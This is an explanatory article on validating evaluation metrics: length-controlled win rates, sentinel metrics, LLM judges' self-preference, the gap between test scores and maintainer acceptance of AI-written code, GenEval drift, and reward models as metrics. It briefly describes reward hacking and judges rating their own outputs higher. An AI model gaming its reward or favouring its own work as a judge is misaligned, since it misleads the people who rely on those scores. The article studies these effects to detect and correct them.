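One sentence in the prompt could change the baseline's win rate by 41 points. The original win rate would still have passed almost any validation, because its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes was 0.94 across 38 models (95% interval roughly 0.87 to 0.97).

The correction is a regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

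probability of a win = logistic[model + w × tanh(d/s) + instruction]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term is the model's advantage over the baseline, and the last accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. In the middle term, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and w is the weight given to length. The tanh function levels off, so lengthening an already long answer has little further effect. After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

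Suppose a model's own term is −0.2, w is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and all the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the terms sum to 0.41, which gives a win rate of 60%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 45%, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer.

On the real leaderboard, the correction moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, up 20 places, while several open models with long answers dropped eight places. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which Dubois and colleagues call a significant increase, although their bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07. The experiment with prompts is better evidence for the correction, which reduced the relative spread of the win rates there from 25% to 10%. Some of the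 remaining spread may be justified, because a more detailed answer can be more useful, but only human ratings of the different versions would show whether it is.

Dubois and colleagues also tried a form of matching, averaging the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. The matched score reached a correlation of 0.95 but was far easier to game than the regression. They could raise it by 40.8 points by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and keeping the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's, compared with 8.5 points for the regression.

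The corrected score still depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a version of Llama 3 trained to obey length limits and found that the model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested.

Researchers studying judges have since reused material from AlpacaEval. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) took some of their test prompts from it in *Who Judges Matters*, and Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reused answers to its instructions in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* AlpacaEval's ranking of the leading models is fragile, because neighbours in the top ten were typically only 1.09 points apart in the snapshot that Awuni and colleagues used.

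Newer judges also score longer answers higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how much the judges were biased towards length and how much they were rewarding completeness.

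### Metrics that see too little

Researchers can also test whether a validation is too easy to pass by entering a metric that cannot judge quality. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, built three of these for translation and called them sentinel metrics. They trained each one to predict WMT's human ratings but showed it only the source text, only the reference or only the translation. (The probes in the work of DiIanni and Deutsch were sentinels of this kind.)

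A sentinel that reads only the translation can at least detect bad grammar. The other two are not given the translation, so they can only learn what kinds of passage tend to get low ratings. The table shows where the sentinels and two real metrics ranked by Pearson correlation on single passages from the 2023 Chinese–English data. Metrics that did not differ significantly share a rank, and 14th is last when outputs are grouped by input.

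| Metric | All outputs together | Grouped by model | Grouped by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4 judge | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET, a trained metric | 9 | 12 | 4 |

When correlation is computed separately for each model, a metric can still score well by recognizing hard passages, just as it can when all models' outputs are pooled. Anyone who groups by model to test whether a metric can filter out one model's bad outputs should therefore also check that the metric clearly beats a sentinel, a baseline metric that sees only the input.

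The leading trained metrics may rely on the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the best in 2023, correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.75) than with human ratings (0.65). Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that similar design and training data probably explain part of the resemblance to the sentinel. But they also found that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored a translation of over 400 characters above 0.9, although human raters had judged many of these perfect or nearly so. Long passages contain more errors on average, so a metric that marks them all down gains correlation even though it underrates the good ones.

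Sentinels are easy to build for other tasks. For a chatbot benchmark, a program that only counts words would work. If an LLM judge's scores agree with human ratings no better than the word count does, that agreement is not evidence that the judge evaluates the content of the answers.

### Judges that favour their own or related models

An LLM judge may give higher scores to text from the model it runs on or from others in the same family. Measuring how often a judge prefers its own family's answers confuses this bias with quality. Awuni and colleagues demonstrated the problem with four families of open models, all now old. The models judged pairs of answers, but never their own. By this measure, Qwen favoured its family by 16.0 percentage points and Yi slightly disfavoured its own. Across the four families, the measure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality.

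The solution is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues compared the support that each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten, but AlpacaEval uses a different judge, so the comparison shows only the scale of the effect. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

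Ansari and colleagues applied the same idea to newer models judging their own answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed it. The ranks below follow from the study's win rates and bias estimates, with 1 the best and 8 the worst:

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
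| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5 rated its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also rated them the best. GPT-5.6 Sol had by far the largest bias toward its own answers. Hiding the models' names did not prevent this bias, and showing them reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

A high correlation can hide a judge's bias towards its own model. Suppose a judge ranks eight models exactly as people do, except that it moves its own from fifth place to second. Spearman's correlation is still 0.86. With 20 models and the same mistake, it is 0.99, so adding models makes the bias harder to see. High overall accuracy can hide the bias too. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular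 tests, which a computer can check. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as one written by an unrelated model.

Not all of this is necessarily favouritism. A judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. To account for this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own inferior answers with equally inferior ones from other models. On AlpacaEval's instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning on average, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after allowing for quality and for how strict each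 judge was. Pombal and colleagues allowed for difficulty and still found a bias, so self-preference probably exists but varies a lot between judges and tasks. Developers should measure it for the judge they use rather than rely on a published average.

A preference that all judges share is harder to detect. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models, now old, chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. Across products, films and research abstracts, the extra preference for a model's own text was only 1.9 points, with an interval of −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as an interest. Human ratings are needed to reveal a shared taste, because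 it stays hidden when judges are compared with one another, as Awuni and Ansari did, or averaged over a panel.

### When the ranking is right but the level is wrong

Judges can also agree with each other and all be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and two clinicians assessed whether 50 medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges passed more answers than the stricter clinician. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.47), so the size of the error depends on which clinician's standard is right. A correlation would not show this error, but the mean absolute error would.

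Automatic tests of code have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. A model writes a change to the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the maintainers of such projects would accept these changes.

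Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 of the problems. They could accept each change or ask for revisions, and did not know who had written it. METR sent them only changes that had passed the tests, and counted changes that failed as rejected. In a small check, the tests wrongly failed a valid change on only one of 27 problems.

Maintainers also differ in what they accept, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.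 The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem.

METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 changes, the 95% interval for the baseline is about 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% accepted could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now old, and the results cover one benchmark and one way of running the models. The study is good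 evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model solves 60% of such problems to a professional standard, but METR says the benchmark can still be useful for comparing models.

As with the LLM judge and the two image generators, the ranking stays the same if the error is the same for every model, which here means maintainers reject the same share of each model's passing changes. But suppose one model passes 70% of the tests and another 60%, and maintainers accept 40% of the first model's passing changes and 60% of the second's. If only accepted changes count, the scores are 28% and 36%, and the ranking reverses.

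METR's data suggest that the shares did differ. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the four models from Anthropic. In an appendix, METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
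| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but is tied for last in the maintainers' judgement. Six of the ten pairs of models keep their order, three reverse and one becomes a tie. METR warns that these estimates are unstable and relies on them only to show that the tests overstate the models' performance. The top three models passed the tests on 60 to 63 problems each, so their order was already doubtful. The study covers only five models, four of them from one developer, which is not enough to estimate how often a ranking by tests would fail.

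A gap between automatic scores and human judgement that grows over time would also distort measurements of progress. METR estimates that scores based on maintainers' judgements rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When it kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no difference.

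## How a validated metric stops matching human judgement

A metric can pass a careful validation and become unreliable a few years later, although nobody has changed its code. The growing disagreement between a fixed metric and human raters, known as benchmark drift, has three main causes:

- New models produce outputs unlike those in the validation. The metric may then score them too high or too low.
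- Developers optimise their models for the metric, so the outputs increasingly contain whatever it overrates. The scores become too high.
- Raters become stricter, as voters on Chatbot Arena did. The metric then looks too lenient, even on old outputs.

The direction of the metric's error is a first clue to its cause. Researchers can check whether raters' standards have changed by asking people to rate some old outputs again. They can detect the effect of optimising for the metric by comparing models whose developers used it with models whose developers did not.

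### GenEval and newer images

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether image generators follow simple instructions. Its 553 prompts specify one or two objects, a number of objects, a colour or a position. An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, finds and counts the objects in each image. To check a colour, the program blanks out the background and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of the boxes the detector draws around the objects. This causes some predictable mistakes. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

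In the original validation, GenEval's result matched human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the raters were unanimous. Many developers of image generators then adopted it as a main benchmark, usually reporting gains of 2 to 3 points over earlier models.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison in December 2025 with eight generators released since 2022. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. The researchers used the original prompts for all eight generators and longer, rewritten prompts for six of them, which makes 14 sets of 553 images and 23,226 annotations. The table shows the percentage of right images for the original prompts. (The last column is an illustration that the next part explains.)

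| Generator | People | GenEval | GenEval's error | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | +2.4 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | −3.1 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | −5.4 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | −7.4 | 68.9 |
| Flux.1 dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | −10.1 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | −8.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | −11.0 | 79.7 |
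| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | −17.7 | 80.2 |

GenEval was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. That error is at least six times as large as the gains developers usually reported. Optimisation and stricter raters can't explain the error, because both would make GenEval's scores look too high, not too low. People also rated the old and new images in the same study, so they presumably applied the same standard to both.

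### Why a correlation would have missed the drift

A correlation check on these eight generators would not have revealed GenEval's errors. The Pearson correlation is 0.98, with a 95% Fisher interval of 0.88 to 1.00. Spearman's is 0.90, and GenEval orders 25 of the 28 pairs as people do. But its mean absolute error is more than 8 points, and it reverses two of the three pairs among the three generators that people rated best. One reversal may mean little, since Gemini and Qwen-Image are only 0.7 points apart in the human ratings. The other is a clear mistake, because people scored Gemini 5.4 points above Bagel and GenEval scored it 3.4 points below.

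The Pearson correlation stays high because the points lie close to a straight line. GenEval's score rises by about 0.7 points for every point of human score, but the correlation doesn't measure how steep that line is.

Much of the growing gap, which Kamath and colleagues attribute to changes in the images, could have arisen without any such changes. Suppose GenEval passes 85% of right images and 15% of wrong ones, whichever generator made them. It would then agree with people on 85% of images, close to the original 83%, and its score would be 15 plus 0.7 times the human score. The last column of the table shows the resulting scores, all within 5 points of the actual ones. With these rates, the two kinds of error cancel for a generator that gets half its images right, but the score is 13 points too low for one that gets 93% right. The two oldest generators got roughly half right, which may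 be part of why GenEval's scores looked accurate at first.

GenEval's error rate also depends on the image, so fixed error rates do not fully explain its disagreement with people. People rated Gemini and Qwen-Image almost equally, but GenEval put them 6 points apart. Dining tables in COCO are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector mistook a table drawn by Bagel for a bench. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) report that one generator's GenEval score rose from 85.0% to 96.4% when a model called NVILA picked the best of 32 images for each prompt. If GenEval failed 15% of correct images whatever they looked like, the score could not have risen that high.

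Newer metrics have a similar problem. VQAScore is the probability that a model that can read images answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. Kamath and colleagues ran it with three such models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. They measured how often a correct image scores higher than an incorrect one, which does not depend on how many images are correct. Each model did well on images from generators older than itself and gradually worse on images from later ones. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, but that alone would explain why the decline began later for newer models only if those models were also better at spotting such mistakes.

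### How drift hid saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. With the rewritten prompts, people judged between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from Flux.1 dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini correct. GenEval's scores for the same images ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%, so future models seemed to have at least 12.8 points left to gain.

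GenEval also made Qwen-Image look like the clear winner among these generators, although people found no reliable difference between them. GenEval's scores differ by 7.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The human scores differ by at most 1.9 points, which could easily be chance with 553 images per generator. Flux.1 dev, released in August 2024, already had a human score of 95.3% with rewritten prompts but only 79.6% on GenEval. Developers could therefore report progress for over a year on a test where the best models were already close to a perfect score by human judgement.

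In 2026, Mun and colleagues re-examined images that GenEval had marked as failures. Their program, EPIC, checks an image against each requirement in the prompt and edits or regenerates it until the checks pass or a budget runs out. GenEval scored EPIC's images at 90.0%. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of the 227 failed images the researchers gave it, or 84%. It accepted all 16 images in the two-object category, but only 29 of 41 in the colour category.

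This result supports the audit, with some reservations. GPT-5.5 checked only images that GenEval had failed, so the 84% is the share of those images that it judged correct, not the share of all correct images that GenEval fails. The figure is also high partly because the generator is good. If 95% of images are correct, then even with the metric in the illustration, 77% of the failed images would be correct. GPT-5.5 is also an automatic metric, and it may be too lenient.

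### Why selection favours overrated outputs

Optimisation can spoil a metric even if new outputs look much like the old ones. Suppose that a program writes four translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score. The metric's errors in this invented example average zero:

| Translation | True quality | Metric's error | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −3 | 77 |
| B | 78 | +6 | 84 |
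| C | 76 | −1 | 75 |
| D | 82 | −2 | 80 |

The program keeps B. A translation picked at random would average 79 on both measures, so B is 5 points higher on the metric and 1 point lower in true quality. The metric is unbiased over all four translations, but it overrates the one the program keeps, because a large positive error can put a translation first.

How much of the gain is real depends on how accurate the metric is among the candidates. If its errors are unrelated to quality and both are normally distributed,

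real gain = gain in metric score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

The last factor is the square of the metric's correlation with quality. If the standard deviation is 3 points for quality and 4 for the metric's errors, the correlation is 0.6 and the factor is 0.36. The best-scoring of 128 candidates will then score about 13 points above average, but its quality will be only about 4.7 points above average.

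Checking the result with a second metric helps only if that metric makes different mistakes. If its errors are as large as the first metric's and correlate with them at 0.5, it will show a gain of 13 × (9 + 0.5 × 16)/25, or 8.8 points. It will then appear to confirm most of an improvement that is largely false.

Random errors in the metric make the gain look too large, but they do not make outputs worse on average. Outputs get worse on average only if the metric systematically favours worse candidates, for example by rewarding fluent mistakes.

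### Translation systems that choose by score

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this on translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model. They generated 128 candidates for each passage and used a metric to choose one. Metrics that need no reference can score each candidate directly. For metrics that need one, they used the candidates as references for one another and kept the candidate with the best average score. They compared the chosen translation with the model's ordinary one, which takes the most likely next word at each step. The table shows averages over 14 language pairs.

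| Translation chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 51.7 |

The first three metrics in the table are trained scorers. Each gave its best score to the translations selected with it, but also gave better scores to those selected with the other two than to the ordinary translations. Only chrF, which matches characters, gave the selected translations lower scores than the ordinary ones.

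Raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally improve on the ordinary translation. In four cases the chosen translations were significantly worse, although other trained metrics had scored them as significantly better.

In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both chose a fluent translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The rater marked accuracy errors worth 10 penalty points in that translation. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22, another trained scorer, scored it lower than the ordinary translation.

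Combining metrics helped because not all of them shared this weakness. The combination that did best in the human evaluation ranked the candidate translations by each of several metrics and selected the candidate with the best average rank. The translations selected this way were significantly better than the ordinary ones.

Earlier studies found that choosing translations by a single metric did improve them. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the gains were mostly in fluency, and that because language models now write fluently, choosing by a metric mainly introduces that metric's biases. Only one person rated each translation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

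A newer example is the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led WMT's 2025 automatic rankings but lost most of that lead in the human rankings. Its training signal included the metric XCOMET-XXL. For English–Icelandic, the automatic score put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people gave its translations 63.2 points out of 100 and Gemini's 77.6. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

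Nobody entered the same system without the metric-based training, so this was not a controlled experiment. For Maasai, the organisers ranked systems only by chrF++, a relative of chrF, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first, but human evaluators ranked it sixth. Its training on other metrics can hardly explain that result. The system was still the best of the smaller, open models for ten language pairs, so the training did not make it bad, and the metrics mostly overstated its quality.

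People may hardly notice a gain of 0.04 in VQAScore, a metric that tests whether an image satisfies its prompt. Mun and colleagues' method, EPIC, raised the average VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896 on 200 DrawBench prompts. EPIC does not optimise VQAScore directly, but it also tests whether an image satisfies its prompt. 25 volunteers judged that EPIC's images matched the prompt better than the generator's first attempts 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 50.1% to 58.0%). The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a small real improvement is plausible.

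### Reward models as metrics

Training a model on a metric repeatedly selects for high scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Each new round of outputs comes from the adjusted model, so training can reach kinds of output that the original model would almost never have produced and on which nobody has tested the reward model. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the intended quality does not.

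Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and metrics do the same job. They differ mainly in how they are used, although reward models also tend to cover more tasks and often include a company's own rules, such as which requests to refuse.

Researchers began training text generators on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE about ten years ago. Some of the resulting models produced text that shared many words with the reference but was not fluent. Metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem, and researchers could then use new metrics for training as well as evaluation. BLEURT, for example, was released in 2020, included in that year's WMT evaluation of metrics, and used as a reward model by 2021.

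Validating a metric for evaluation does not validate it as a training target. A correlation with human judgement on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that the metric will match human judgement on the extreme outputs that training favours. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

It is sensible to keep a separate metric for the final evaluation, but that metric may not be independent of the reward model used in training. Developers commonly use metrics, including LLM judges, to create training data for reward models. A reward model can inherit a judge's preferences from this data, and a similar judge will then overrate the model trained with it. Comparing research on metrics with research on reward models, Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of the works cited in one field came from the other, and argues that reward model researchers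 therefore repeat mistakes already known from work on metrics.

### Metrics that have lasted

Some metrics have lasted much better than GenEval. In the 2025 WMT results, YiSi-1 from 2019 and chrF from 2015 agreed with people on single passages better than LLM judges did. Gehrmann tested a version of CometKiwi from 2022 on difficult pairs of translations, where the task was to pick the one that people had rated higher:

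| Language pair | CometKiwi (2022) | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| English–Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| German–English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese–English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi, with 550 million parameters, matched or beat the two much larger language models on translations out of English but came last on translations into English.

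Gehrmann also tested whether metrics could detect whether a summary's content came from the article. A scorer that other researchers trained for this task in 2023 correlated at 0.59 with human verdicts, while none of the LLM judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. The scorer had the advantage of being trained on ratings of the same kind of summary.

Kamath and colleagues introduced the image metric Soft-TIFA with GenEval's replacement. It uses a separate question to check each object, attribute and relation in the prompt. Its agreement with people fell less than VQAScore's on generators newer than the underlying model, but the researchers warn that it may still drift over a longer period.

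These metrics all measure something narrow, and most check the output against something specific, such as a reference translation, a source article or one requirement of a prompt. That probably makes them less sensitive to a change in style than a single question about the whole output would be. WMT also commissions new references for each year's texts, so YiSi-1 and chrF use new references even though their formulas stay the same. But only the Soft-TIFA result compares a metric's agreement with people across generators of different ages. The other results show that an old metric can still compete with newer ones, but not that its agreement with people has stayed the same.

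Few developers now optimise for chrF or YiSi-1, which may be another reason they have lasted. CometKiwi's results suggest that optimising for a metric can make it less reliable. The 2022 version still did well on translations into German and Chinese, but when Kovacs and colleagues used a 2023 version to choose translations, that version's score rose from 76.8 to 85.5 while human ratings did not generally improve.

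## When to revise or retire a metric

A metric that has drifted from human judgement may still be good enough for some uses. GenEval scores, for example, could still separate strong image generators from weak ones when they were far too low for the newest generators. A fall in agreement with people is therefore too vague a reason to change a metric. Developers should base the conditions for revising or retiring a metric on how people use its scores, and publish those conditions before anyone knows whose model a change would help.

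### Conditions for revision

Developers can test each of these conditions on a sample of outputs that people have rated.

1. The metric's error is larger than the differences people report. This holds if even the lower end of the 95% interval for a model's error exceeds the usual gain. Such an error can hide a real gain or create a false one. People who only compare models should test the difference between two models' errors instead, since equal errors cancel.
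2. The metric gets the order of close competitors wrong more often than the use allows. Suppose a developer can accept one wrong pair in ten, and the metric reverses 5 of 12 close pairs that people clearly separate. The 95% interval for its error rate is then 15% to 72%, so the metric fails. If it reverses 2 of 12, the interval is 2% to 48%, and the developer needs more pairs. (Pairs that share a model are not independent, so the real intervals are wider.)
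3. The metric consistently favours one kind of system. This holds if its average error differs between that kind and the rest by more than the usual lead on the leaderboard, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. Such a bias rewards developers for building the favoured kind.
4. People find the benchmark saturated but the metric does not. This holds if people rate the leading models as almost perfect and can't separate them, while the metric's scores still leave room for improvement. Developers may then spend months chasing gains that no longer exist.
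5. The task or the intended raters have changed. The original validation then answers a question that nobody is asking any more. To test for a change of raters, developers can have the new raters judge some old outputs and check whether the metric agrees with them clearly less than it did with the old ones.

A metric that makes large errors, ranks models in the wrong order or unfairly favours some of them needs to be corrected or replaced, because new test items scored in the same way would have the same problem. Saturation requires new test items, because even a perfect scorer can't separate models that all get nearly everything right. A new task requires new items and new human ratings. A change of raters requires only new ratings at first, and a new metric if the old one agrees poorly with those ratings.

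### How to audit a metric

An audit repeats the original validation on newer outputs:

1. Decide in advance what triggers an audit, such as a new model taking the lead or six months passing. Then draw a random sample of each new model's outputs.
2. Add some outputs from the original validation as anchors, to show whether the raters' standard has moved, as it did on Chatbot Arena.
3. Remove the models' names, the dates and the metric's scores, shuffle old and new outputs together, and have people rate them under the original instructions.
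4. For each model, subtract the human score from the metric's score on the same outputs, and calculate a 95% interval for this gap.
5. Compare the gaps with the published conditions. If the gap on the anchors has grown by 3 points since the validation, stricter raters probably account for about 3 points of a new model's 8-point gap.

The wording of the questions also matters. When Kamath and colleagues audited GenEval, they asked raters whether each image matched its prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well-formed. They needed only the first answer, but asking both questions helped raters keep the two judgements separate. All three raters agreed on 85.1% of the images.

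The number of outputs to rate depends on how often the metric and the raters disagree. Suppose both give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree on 15% of outputs. For each output, the metric's verdict minus the raters' verdict is 1, 0 or −1, and the gap is the average of these differences. Their variance is 0.15 minus the square of the gap, so it is at most 0.15. The 95% interval is therefore about ±1.96 × √(0.15/n) for n outputs. For a margin of 3 points,

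n = 0.15 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 640 rated outputs per model

| Share of outputs on which they disagree | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 213 | 1,921 |
| 15% | 230 | 640 | 5,762 |
| 25% | 384 | 1,067 | 9,604 |

With 553 images per generator, the GenEval audit would have had a margin of error of 3.2 points on the gap between automatic and human scores, if the two disagreed on 15% of images. The margin is wider when comparing two models' gaps, because both gaps are uncertain. With 640 outputs from each model, it is about 4.2 points.

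A high overall agreement rate can hide a weak category. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks through conversation, includes a manual audit of 2,880 decisions by an LLM judge. The judge's decisions matched the auditor's in 94.0% of cases overall, but in only 81.6% of those about whether an agent's initiative had been beneficial. That category had only 190 decisions, so it hardly affected the overall rate. One author checked all the decisions, which came from 100 dialogues, so the audit is less precise than 2,880 independent ratings would be.

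Human raters also need checking. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared an LLM judge and the usual human reviewers with the same audited labels over time. The reviewers' scores against these labels rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Which of the two did better depended on the quality being rated, and changed between samples and over time. That is a good reason to have experts repeat a small share of the ratings in any audit.

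### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Suitable when | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the scores | The errors follow a stable pattern | Usually leaves the order of models unchanged |
| Replace the scorer | The order is wrong or one kind of system has an advantage | Does not make the test items harder |
| Rebuild the benchmark | The items are saturated or the task has changed | Old and new scores are not comparable |
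| Retire the metric | A better one exists for the same use | People may carry on using it |

Recalibrating means converting the metric's scores to the human scale with a formula fitted to models that people have rated. In the earlier illustration, GenEval's score was roughly 15 plus 0.7 times the human score, so the conversion subtracts 15 and divides by 0.7. This cuts the mean absolute error over the eight generators from about 8 points to 3. It raises Gemini's score from 75.4 to 86.3, compared with a human score of 93.1. But Gemini still ranks below Bagel, even though people rated Gemini higher, because the conversion preserves the order of the scores. The error on a ninth generator would probably be larger, since the formula was fitted to these eight.

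According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a simple correction is enough to recalibrate a judge if the ratio between human and judge scores is stable. In the retail domain, both judges' scores correlated with human scores at more than 0.9, which supports a linear correction. For some measures, however, a single correction fails because the human scores themselves change.

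Replacing the scorer often means switching an LLM judge to a newer version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same machine learning research proposals. The table shows the change in average score, measured in standard deviations of the scores, for 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Kendall correlation between versions | Change in the top 30% |
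|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

The new Mistral judge no longer distinguished between most of the proposals. It gave 93% of them the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. The new Gemma judge scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than its predecessor did, so its average score changed little. Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, because running the same version twice also changes the selection. Switching to the new version added turnover beyond that noise of 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

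Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before relying on it. If the scores bunch on one value, developers should not use the judge. If the ranking changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, they should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, they can recalibrate. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing much of their data, but then applied them unchanged to the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test correctly indicated that recalibration would be enough, but it underestimated the shift, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the fixed set and 0.73 on a larger sample.

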